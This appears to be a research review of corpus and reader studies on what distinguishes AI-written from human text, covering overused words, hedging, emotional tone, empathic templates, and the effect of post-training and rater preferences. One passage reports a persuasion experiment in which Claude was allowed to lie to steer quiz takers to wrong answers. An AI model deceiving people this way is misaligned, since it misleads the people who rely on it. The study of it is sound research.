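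Finally, the team trained classifiers to tell human stories from AI ones. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. A classifier that labeled every story AI would be right five times out of six but would score only 45%.

| What the classifier used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 257 story features | 93.2% |
| 30 of the most reliable story features | 84.8% |
| 39 style features | 85.8% |
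| All 304 features | 96.0% |
| The text itself | 99.9% |

A classifier that reads the text does not need the story features, but they are harder to remove. When Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to get rid of clichés and overwritten passages, the story-feature classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9%. Three of the models wrote stories about half as long as the human ones, but length does not explain the results, because the classifier did equally well on a set with matched lengths.

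Narrators explicitly comment on the theme in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones. There are no subplots in 79% of the AI stories and 57% of the human ones. The protagonist's choices settle the outcome in 69% of the AI stories and 46% of the human ones, and smells are among the main sensory details in 82% and 57%. Like *StoryScope*, *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) found an emphasis on the senses. The four models it tested, in English and German, wrote more than human authors about places as characters perceive them, and generally less about places in which characters act.

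The 77% figure warrants some caution. Each prompt included the characters, setting and thematic direction of the human story, which may have made the models more likely to spell out the theme. The human stories had also been published, so they are a poor guide to how amateurs write.

### Which differences a reader could notice

Many of the measurements fit what Russell's experienced readers reported, though the readers judged articles and some of the measurements come from fiction.

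| What readers reported | Closest measurement | Evidence from one text |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite AI words | GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people | Strong if the word appears |
| Short, choppy sentences in human articles | 32% of sentences in newspaper paragraphs, 1 to 4% in newer models' | Strong if the text is long enough |
| Few dashes in AI articles | Very few in GPT-4o's news paragraphs | Weak in a short text |
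| Over-explaining | Narrator comments on theme in 77% of AI stories, 52% of human ones | Weak |
| Lack of originality | Less varied phrases, openings and plots | Weak; clearer across many texts |

Some words and phrases are much stronger evidence of machine authorship than others. If occurrences are random, the published figures imply that "tapestry" would appear in about 0.17% of human passages of 500 words and 23% of GPT-4o's, a likelihood ratio of around 140. A single appearance would therefore raise the probability of machine authorship from 10% to 94%. This applies only to GPT-4o and a similar mix of genres, and more than three quarters of GPT-4o's passages would not contain the word. The phrase "one of the most" has a ratio of only about 3 at that length, so one appearance would raise the probability from 10% to 25%. Few people would notice that difference in frequency without counting.

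A narrator who explains the theme is easy to notice but is even weaker evidence. The ratio is 77 to 52, or about 1.5, which raises a 10% probability of machine authorship to 14%. The classifier did well because it combined many such features, though they overlap a good deal. Using only the questions about characters gave a score of 80%, but removing them lowered the full set's score by only about one point.

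Participial clauses fall somewhere in between. If the differences between paired passages are normally distributed, GPT-4o used more of these clauses than the human author in about 92% of pairs. A reader with only one passage would need a sense of how many are usual for the genre, but wouldn't need to know the grammatical term. Russell's category of sentence structure could include such impressions.

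Readers can notice a repeated opening only if they see several stories. If a model begins 22% of its stories the same way, someone who reads ten of them has a 68% chance of seeing that opening at least twice. If the share is 4%, the chance falls to 6%. Participants in most detection experiments would miss this cue altogether if the machine texts came from several models or covered set topics.

### Effects of prompt, genre and the human baseline

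Rewording a prompt does not usually make a model write like a person. Nieth and colleagues tried several versions of their prompt for conversations, which changed the distances but not the ranking of the models. Adding up to three human examples generally helped only a little, although it greatly improved the stories and news of Llama 8B, the smaller Llama model. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that prompting could reduce some of ChatGPT's differences only marginally.

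Even when asked for a light edit, language models change the mix of word classes in an essay more than people do. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models told to make minimal edits to people's essays still cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%.

Further training can do much more. Reinhart's annotated reading list, *llm style*, describes a 2025 study by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko in which training models on real tweets greatly reduced the differences in Biber's features. A standard chatbot's quirks may therefore be missing from a version adapted to one kind of writing.

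Genre affects how much human and machine-written text differ and which features reveal the difference. Reinhart's classifiers for telling one model from human authors were typically 93 to 98% accurate, even on a second collection of mixed genres. Their accuracy dropped sharply on research abstracts by GPT-3.5, and the classifiers trained on base models did no better than guessing. In Nieth and colleagues' study, separate classifiers for each register were 92 to 99% accurate, but a single classifier for all five registers reached only 88%.

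The highest of those figures, 99% for conversation, partly reflects the choice of human texts. These were transcripts of recorded speech, while the models were told to write a conversation, which was likely to produce something closer to a script. A playwright's dialogue might also be easy to distinguish from the transcripts. Clark, Martin and Mahowald had a similar problem with chats, which they compared with film and television subtitles. Their student essays are more comparable because people and models answered the same assignments.

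The choice of human text for comparison can reverse a result. Massaro found less varied vocabulary in text by models than in general human text. According to *llm style*, Mizumoto, Yasuda and Tamura (2024) found more varied vocabulary in GPT-3.5's essays than in those by students learning English as a foreign language. A teacher of such students would therefore need to look for more varied vocabulary than usual, and a newspaper editor for less.

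A human writer's style also varies from one page to the next. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) therefore measured how much two consecutive passages of the same human text differ, and compared a model's continuation against that variation. Human writing may also change over the years, especially as people pick up phrases from chatbots. Because later collections may include model output under human names, Nieth and colleagues used only human texts from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

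## Corpus measurements of hedging and emotional tone

People often complain that chatbots hedge too much and that their prose is emotionally flat. Researchers can test both complaints by counting, but the result depends on what they count. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "it seems", but a writer can also avoid taking a position without using one. "Flat" is even vaguer, and in the translation study some readers applied it to a human translation they thought was the machine's.

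### Grounded and performed uncertainty

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, distinguished two ways of sounding uncertain. Grounded markers, which Bakhshi calls genuine, indicate how strong the evidence is or where it comes from, as in "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond to targeted therapy." Performed markers sound cautious without specifying what is uncertain or why. For example, a writer might call a question "deeply nuanced", or say that the answer depends on how one defines causation without ever defining it.

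The study compared 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by experts, non-experts and language models. The experts' texts came from magazines and similar outlets such as Aeon and the New Yorker, and the non-experts' texts came mostly from the blogging site Medium and a small magazine. All the human texts predate ChatGPT. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the model texts in answer to questions drawn from the experts' topics.

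| Texts by | Grounded markers per sentence | Performed markers per sentence | Performed markers as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.283 | 0.057 | 17% |
| Non-experts | 0.182 | 0.058 | 24% |
| Models | 0.242 | 0.114 | 32% |

Adding the two columns gives 0.356 markers per sentence for the models and 0.340 for the experts, so the models marked uncertainty only slightly more often overall. But they used twice as many empty markers, about 12 per text compared with five for an expert. Readers who complain about hedging may be reacting to these.

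The groups overlap a good deal, so the cue is weak evidence about any single text. If the densities were normally distributed, a randomly chosen model text would contain more performed markers than a randomly chosen expert text about 69% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The prompt is a bigger problem because it told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi suggests that this instruction raised the number of grounded markers and probably reduced the performed ones, which would mean that models normally do worse. But the instruction might just as easily have added performed markers, such as sentences about how complex everything is. There are no texts written without the instruction to compare against, so we cannot tell which way it biased the result.

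The same doubt applies to the endings. Eighteen of the 75 model texts left the question open at the end, compared with two of the experts' texts and six of the non-experts'. About three quarters of the model texts ended with a unifying conclusion, but so did about two thirds of the human texts, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

A language model also did the labelling, and Bakhshi did not formally check its labels against those of human coders. Whether a phrase is grounded or performed often depends on the sentences around it, so people might also disagree about the labels. Bakhshi found no significant differences between the four models, but the sample included only 12 and 13 texts from two of them, too few to show that all four hedge alike.

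### A task in which models hedged less than people

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found the opposite pattern in online chats, where human persuaders used about 40% more hedges than language models did, relative to the length of their messages. Participants answered ten two-choice quiz questions while a partner tried to talk them into the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either another participant, who could earn a bonus for being persuasive, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3.

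Claude was also more persuasive. Quiz takers gave its suggested answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Words such as "absolutely" and "completely" predicted whether people complied, and Claude used them more often than people did. Hedging did not predict compliance, so Claude's lower rate of hedging did not seem to explain its advantage.

The task probably explains much of the low hedging rate. The prompt allowed the models to lie and told them to convince their partner, keep messages very short and leave out disclaimers. Nobody told the human persuaders to write in this style. Like the models, they knew the correct answer to most questions, so ignorance does not explain their extra hedges.

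The count is crude because it used a standard list of hedging words that includes "would", "should" and "about", whatever they mean in context. In one sample chat, Claude claimed that "darwin wrote about beagles", and "about" would have counted as a hedge. The lists of emphatic words omit "definitely", although Claude used it in several of the sample chats.

The result also changes if we count hedges per conversation. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, so at the published rates a quiz taker would have seen roughly three and a half times as many hedges from Claude as from a person. A reader who didn't allow for length could think the model hedges more.

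The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because they mostly counted different things. Liu and colleagues' list of hedges includes "may", "might" and "probably", but Bakhshi classes these words as grounded markers, which the models used about 15% less often than the experts. The persuasion experiment would not have counted a performed marker such as "deeply nuanced" as a hedge, and one of its lists of emphatic words includes "deeply". Bakhshi's grounded category also contains words that aren't hedges, such as "certainly" and "must", so even this comparison is rough.

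Genre and task plausibly explain the rest of the difference. One set of models had to write reflective essays about uncertainty, and the other had to win an argument in a few lines. But the studies also used different models and different kinds of human writers. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers would need to give the same models both tasks and count the same words. Neither count measures whether a model hedges where it is more likely to be wrong.

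Less hedging did not make Claude pass for human. At the end of the quiz, 91% of the people who had chatted with Claude thought their partner was an AI, as did 51% of those who had chatted with a person. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3, well above the scores of most ordinary readers in the earlier experiments. The length of Claude's messages probably helped people identify it.

A text can also be noncommittal as a whole. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 69% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access to it. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

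Models can also remove hedges when they edit. In another part of that study, one student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, deleted "perhaps". It also reversed the student's reason, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. The evidence supports the claim that recent models make more vague references to complexity than people do in argumentative essays, at least when the prompt mentions uncertainty, but not the broader claim that models hedge too much.

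### What "flat" can mean

Someone who calls a text emotionally flat might mean that it contains little emotion, or that the emotion hardly changes from sentence to sentence. After reading many texts from the same source, they might mean that the texts all have the same emotional tone. In the invented example below, each of five sentences has an emotional intensity from 0 to 10. The standard deviation measures how far the sentences' intensities typically are from the text's average.

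| Text | Intensity of each sentence | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 4, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| B | 1, 0, 9, 2, 8 | 4 | 3.7 |
| C | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Texts A and B have the same average emotional intensity, but A stays at one level while B is calm for two sentences and then intense. Text C is as even as A but much less emotional. A program that counts emotional words in a whole text would distinguish C from the others, but not A from B.

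If a model wrote a hundred stories that all followed the pattern of text B, each would have plenty of variation, and someone who read only one would have no reason to call it flat. After ten, though, the reader would know when the intense part was coming.

### How much emotion there is

Language models add emotional words when they edit text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compared how students and three models revised the same 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote their drafts in 2021 and revised them after receiving comments from an expert, and the models revised the same drafts later. The researchers counted words that a standard dictionary associates with particular emotions. The models increased the proportion of positive words by 37 to 54% and of negative words by 24 to 38%, while the students' revisions typically changed each emotion category by less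 than 5%. The paper's introduction overstates the models' increase as roughly a doubling.

Part of the increase may come from the models' changes to grammar. They cut pronouns and used words like "the" and "this" 25 to 50% less often. If an editor removes ten such words from a 100-word passage that contains ten emotional words, the proportion of emotional words rises by 11%, even though the passage is no more emotional. This effect is probably too small to explain the whole increase.

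The cuts may also explain why a text with more emotional words can seem colder. One student had compared self-driving cars to something out of *Back to the Future*, but Gemini 2.5 Flash removed the reference and wrote about a "relentless pursuit of technological advancement". In the experiment with essays about money, heavy users of the model found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as other participants were with theirs. Readers who find such prose flat may be reacting to the loss of the writer's own voice.

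Models' emotional tone in conversation is often more positive than people's. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) gave copies of eight models different social roles and had them chat in groups. They compared nearly 180,000 of the resulting messages with about 320,000 from existing collections of human conversations. The models' messages were more positive on average and contained fewer words of disagreement or negation. In tests with one small Llama model, the tone became even more positive as groups grew beyond five members.

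Human messages contained more emotional words overall, so the models' messages were more cheerful but less emotional. The editing study found the reverse, with negative words increasing as well. However, the human conversations are a narrow sample of how people talk, because they took place between pairs of paid strangers discussing set topics or playing characters.

The positive bias also varied between models. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, both trained to reason before answering, were less positive than the other six, and o3 did not differ significantly from one of the two human collections. Bian and colleagues also found that preferred answers were more positive than rejected ones in two public datasets of answers that people or graders had compared. Preference tuning may therefore contribute to the bias.

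Other tasks give different results. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in sentiment between Claude and the human persuaders. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) had models reply to social media posts and continue them, and found that the models' text conveyed less positive emotion than the original posts. Model text is not consistently more or less emotional than human text.

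### Variation within a text

There is surprisingly little evidence that emotion varies less within a model's text. *DSIPA* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that models write with a steadier emotional tone than people. Its detector asks GPT-4 to rewrite a text several times in a neutral style, scores the sentiment of each version, and measures how much the sentiment has changed. The sentiment changes less when a model wrote the text, and the detector identified text by GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with 85 to 92% accuracy.

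This shows that sentiment scores are more stable under rewriting, not that they vary less between sentences. Text B in the example could keep its peaks through every rewrite. A simpler explanation for the stability is that GPT-4 does the rewriting, and a text by a similar model may already be close to what GPT-4 would write, so it has less to change. The detector also worked well on computer code, which makes it doubtful that it responds mainly to emotion.

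Bakhshi divided each text into stretches of up to 50 words and measured how evenly rhetorical devices, such as lists of three and rhetorical questions, were spread across them. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, the models scored 0.75, the experts 0.67 and the non-experts 0.70. The human writers bunched their devices more than the models did, perhaps where the argument needed emphasis.

Length may account for some of that difference. The same dozen devices can fill a larger share of the stretches in a short text than in a long one, which raises the short text's score. The models had a target of 1,500 words, and the average length across all three groups suggests that the human texts were longer.

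None of these studies ran a direct test, which would involve scoring every sentence in matched human and model texts for emotional intensity and comparing the standard deviations.

### Sameness across texts

The evidence for flatness is strongest when many texts are compared. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, collected replies to 101 Reddit posts by people asking for support. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote 303 of the replies, and freelancers with a background in psychology wrote 290. Raters gave the models' replies average empathy scores between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the freelancers' replies.

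To find out what the replies had in common, the researchers defined ten tactics, such as giving advice or sharing a similar experience, and human annotators marked the phrases that used each one. This turned every reply into a sequence of tactics. The researchers then searched for a pattern that fitted as many of the models' replies as possible and covered as much of each one as possible. The resulting template has these steps:

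1. The reply may open with the writer's own feelings, as in "I'm so sorry to hear that".
2. It paraphrases the post or reassures the person that their feelings are normal, in any order and as often as it likes.
3. It may add another expression of feeling or some encouragement.
4. It gives advice or information, or paraphrases the post again.
5. It returns to reassurance, feelings or encouragement, or suggests a different way of seeing the problem.
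6. It repeats step 4, then step 5, then step 4 once more.

A shorter reply also matches the template if it ends after step 4 or any later step. Because the researchers had built the template from these replies, they tested it on 1,000 new posts with newer models. This time the human replies were popular Reddit comments of at least 100 words, and a language model marked the tactics.

| Replies by | Replies that match the template | Share of each matching reply it covers |
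|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | 83–90% | 85–92% |
| Freelancers | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 | 60–83% | 81–91% |
| Reddit users | 6% | 90% |

The template is fairly loose, since most steps allow several tactics in any order. It doesn't include questions, offers of help or stories about the writer's own life. Reddit users told such stories in 68% of their replies and the freelancers in 17%, while the three models in the first study told none. The gap between people and models therefore comes partly from what the models leave out and partly from the order in which they say things. A chatbot would have to invent personal stories, which is a good reason to leave them out.

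The second set of replies also includes a real example of similar averages with different variation. GPT-4o's replies averaged 179 words and the Reddit users' 183, but the standard deviations were 8 and 99 words. The models' instructions set a 150-word limit, which GPT-4o usually exceeded by a similar amount, and the Reddit users had no limit, so some of GPT-4o's uniformity comes from the prompt.

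How much the template would help a reader identify a machine-written reply depends on who else might have written it. A reply from one of the models is only about twice as likely to match the template as one from a freelancer, so a match raises a 10% probability of machine authorship to around 19%. The models' replies are 9 to 13 times as likely to match as those from Reddit users, in which case a match raises the same 10% to between 51 and 59%. A person who receives a single reply is unlikely to notice the pattern, and the empathy ratings suggest that they will probably like it. Someone who moderates a support forum and reads hundreds of replies is much better placed to notice the repetition.

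Model-written text is also more uniform over longer periods. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared people's writing over several years with model-written texts of similar length on the same topics. People varied more from year to year on 70 to 80% of the measured features of thought and emotion. A classifier that used only this variability distinguished human from model-written series with 94% accuracy, while always answering "model" would have scored 75%. Showing the models earlier texts made almost no difference. Some of this gap would remain even if a model could imitate any one of the human texts perfectly, because the people had years of new experiences between texts and the models had none.

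## Comparisons of training stages: where the regularities come from

The only machine-written text that Russell's experienced readers judged came from finished assistants such as GPT-4o and Claude, so they may recognise machine writing in general or only the habits that post-training adds. If they recognise machine writing in general, they should also be able to spot a base model's text.

Two earlier results make that doubtful. Clark's readers could not recognise text by GPT-3, a base model, and in Reinhart's study the base versions of Llama 3 had more human-like grammar than the assistant versions. But Clark's readers were untrained, and untrained readers often fail to recognise text by assistants too. A better comparison uses versions of one model from different points in its training, because they share the same design and pretraining.

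### One model at four stages

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of OLMo 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The four are the base model and the versions produced by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version continued the same human stories: 3,023 from the New Yorker, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from the self-publishing site StoryStar. The researchers cut every story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had each version write five continuations from each cut. They compared the continuations with the author's own text.

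To measure topic movement, a program turned each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences of similar meaning. The distance between the lists for neighbouring sentences is the size of the topic jump. The standard deviation of the jumps divided by their average measures how uneven they are, so a story that dwells on one subject and then leaps to another scores higher than one that moves on by the same amount every time. A classifier also labelled the main emotion of each sentence, and another program measured how much the style varied from one continuation to the next. The table gives the results for the New Yorker stories.

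| Measure | Human authors | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic movement, compared with human | – | −8.0% | −15.1% | −22.2% | −22.2% |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
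| Variation in style, human = 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The final version's average jump between topics was slightly larger than the human one, but its jumps were more alike in size. Sadness and fear were a little more common than in the human text, so it had not lost every emotion. The emotion figures measure how much emotion there is, not how much it varies from sentence to sentence.

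According to the paper, post-training left every emotional measure further from the human level than in the base model. The published figures barely support this for neutral sentences and don't support it for the other measures. The supervised version was closest to the human authors, with about 37% of its sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity, compared with 41% of theirs. Preference tuning then cut the share to 22%, so most of the shortfall in strong emotion appeared at that stage.

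The first step in the table is harder to interpret because the prompt changed along with the model. The base model received only the beginning of the story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it in the same style and voice. When Li and colleagues gave the base model a similar instruction as plain text, its topic movement became almost exactly as uneven as the human authors' in the New Yorker and workshop stories, and slightly more uneven in the StoryStar ones. The 8% gap seems to depend on the missing instruction, and nearly all of the final gap in topic movement probably comes from post-training.

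The same check weakens the result for style. In the New Yorker stories, the instruction alone reduced the base model's variation from 3.0 to 0.7 times the human level (these numbers are on a different scale from the table's). Supervised fine-tuning reduced it only a little further, to 0.52. In the other two collections, the instruction made almost no difference.

Comparing the supervised fine-tuned version with the preference-tuned version avoids this problem, because both received the same instruction. Across five continuations of the same opening, the preference-tuned version's style varied less than half as much as the supervised version's. Both are versions of one model, so the drop cannot come from comparing one model with many human writers.

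The base model still did not write like the human authors. Even with the instruction, 69% of its sentences in the New Yorker stories expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity. Li and colleagues suspect that emotional genres are over-represented in text from the web. The sampling temperature of 1.2, which raises the chance of unlikely words, may also have contributed to the difference. The base model's sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 for the human authors. An attentive reader might well notice such long sentences, but they are a different cue from the tidy, even prose that people associate with chatbots.

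The share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity also fell between the base and finished versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, from 55–68% to 33–39%. The finished models ended up much closer to the human share of 41% than OLMo did, at 21%, so the degree of flattening depends on how a company trains its model.

Li and colleagues also consider whether post-training simply works like good editing, trimming excess emotion and making the style consistent. They reply that the New Yorker stories were professionally edited, yet the final model's emotional tone differs most from theirs. The model's continuations also varied little with the source of the story. The share of sentences with strong emotion differed by 18 percentage points between the three human collections, but by only three between the model's versions of them. The study did not include readers, so it is unclear how much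 of this they would notice.

### Overused words and the people who rate answers

The word "delve" is perhaps the best-known sign of AI writing. To find others like it, Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, first searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had risen steeply between 2020 and 2024. They discarded words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. Twenty-one of the 50 words were also more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals, including "delves", which had risen from 0.2 to 14.4 uses per million words.

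ChatGPT used these words far more often than physics and computing abstracts, news or Wikipedia did, so the overuse probably did not come from pretraining. A popular theory is that the words are common in the English of the people who rate chatbot answers, for instance in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of regional varieties of English. But the collection had only about a million words for most varieties, too few to measure the frequency of a word that biomedical authors used about once per million words in 2020.

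They also measured how predictable the abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2. To the base version, ChatGPT's abstracts were about as predictable as the human ones. To the chat version, which had also gone through post-training, ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable (0.89 against 1.05, where lower means more predictable). This suggests that the regularities come from post-training, but the measurement covers the whole text, not the 21 words in particular.

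If raters like such words, preference tuning would teach a model to use them. To test whether people like them, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts, one with at least three of the words and one with none. They showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, people chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. They may already have heard that the word was a sign of AI. The abstracts with the listed words may also have been worse, because ChatGPT had to include words such as "surpasses" whether or not they suited the study.

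The follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), avoided some of these problems. It had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 half-finished abstracts. Per million words, the post-trained version used "underscore" 125 times and "nuanced" 51 times, while the base version used "underscore" four times and "nuanced" less than once. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and all but one of these were also more frequent than in the human text. Some of the words, such as "radar", were accidents of the sample.

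For the new preference test, the post-trained Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. The researchers removed versions containing the most notorious words, scored the rest by how many words typical of the post-trained model they contained, and paired high-scoring with low-scoring versions of the same abstract that were the same length. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the high-scoring version.

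The evidence for this preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The main analysis treats all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but it tests whether the share is above zero, when it should test against 50%. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives the 2.4-point preference a p-value of around 0.13. When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time. They may have become suspicious of that word too.

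There is good evidence that a post-trained model overuses these words and its base version does not. The evidence that raters' preference for the words causes this overuse is suggestive at best, and a preference of two or three points looks much too small to explain a thirtyfold increase.

### How a slight preference can grow

Preference tuning can turn a weak preference into a strong habit, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give a formula for it. They argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour text that feels familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. The formula treats the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as the sum of its real quality and its familiarity:

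r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the base model's probability of the answer, which serves as a measure of familiarity. The number α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise. Training raises the reward but also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The best possible result of such training is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

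If several answers are equally good, the r_true term is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers rather than single words and is built into the model.

Suppose a base model sets its stories in one of four equally good places, and α is 0.1. Under the standard model of preferences, a rater who compares a story set in the most common place with one set in the rarest will choose the common one 53.5% of the time.

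| Setting | Base model | Trained with β = 0.1 (γ = 2) | Trained with β = 0.02 (γ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 40% | 53% | 84% |
| School | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Hospital | 20% | 13% | 1% |
| Car wash | 10% | 3% | 0.02% |

The same reasoning applies to preferences unrelated to familiarity. If raters really prefer one version of a text to another 52.4% of the time, as in the follow-up experiment on overused words, ideal training would multiply the odds of the preferred version by 2.6 with β = 0.1 and by about 120 with β = 0.02. Real training stops short of this ideal, but in principle a tiny preference can produce a large change.

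To check that the bias exists, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to judge an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates cannot be used directly in the formula because they are based on the average probability per token rather than the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and an answer with a low probability may be clumsily written, so some of the apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for better writing.

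### Why so many stories have lighthouses

The typicality account predicts that post-training exaggerates whatever the base model already favours. Repeated story elements are a good test of this. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* collected 20,000 stories from GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small version of OLMo, using prompts as short as "Write a story". The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Of Claude's stories, 56% had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

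Hamilton and Mimno then counted these words in 2,700 recent novels and in OLMo 3's public training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels, 2007–2021 | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

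The models did not copy these frequencies from novels or the web. The post-training data is a more likely source, especially for the names, but "Elias" was still 46 times as common in the generated stories as in that data, and "lighthouse" about 300 times as common. Only 3.8% of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 most typical words. The share was 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% for preference tuning and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

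This pattern fits the idea that the later stages teach the habit, but it is not strong evidence. In absolute numbers, the supervised data contained more than twice as many of these stories as the other two stages together. For preference tuning, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. A model learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, so if lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, those pairs would not teach it to favor lighthouses. The training data of the other three models are secret.

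The results also do not fit the simplest form of the typicality account, because lighthouse keepers are not typical of human fiction. However, the account depends on what the base model would write in response to a particular prompt, which cannot be inferred from overall word frequencies. A base model might already slightly favour a lighthouse after "Write a story", and sharpening could amplify that tendency. Giving OLMo's base model the same prompts would be an easy way to test this.

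Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction or contain adult material, and training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and sex. A lonely lighthouse keeper is a safe subject because it involves neither. Models may also have learned the pattern from other models' output, since most of OLMo's post-training stories come from a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody has retrained a model without the lighthouse stories to see whether it stops writing about Elias.

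### Changing the prompt or the training

Some researchers have tried to remove the regularities, which tests their origin better than counting words does. The simplest method is to forbid the overused words. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tried this with names, and the models concentrated on other names instead. They also used real names less than half as often. The sharpened distribution in the table of settings explains why a ban achieves so little. If γ is 6 and "village" is forbidden, the probability of "school" rises to 92%.

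Asking for several answers at once works better. Zhang and colleagues had models write five responses and state the probability of each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and restored about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Post-training evidently changed what the models write by default more than what they are able to write.

Further training can change the default too. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by the author. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They split the books into short passages, had GPT-4o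 describe the content of each, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They excluded the passages that the writers and models later had to imitate.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. For the trained writers, the odds ratio for choosing the AI excerpt rose from 0.13 to 1.87 on quality and from 0.16 to 8.16 on faithfulness to the author's style. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so 8.16 means that they chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, not the 89% that simple odds of 8.16 to 1 would give. The table converts all the results to percentages this way.

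| Judges and question | AI chosen, prompting only | AI chosen, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

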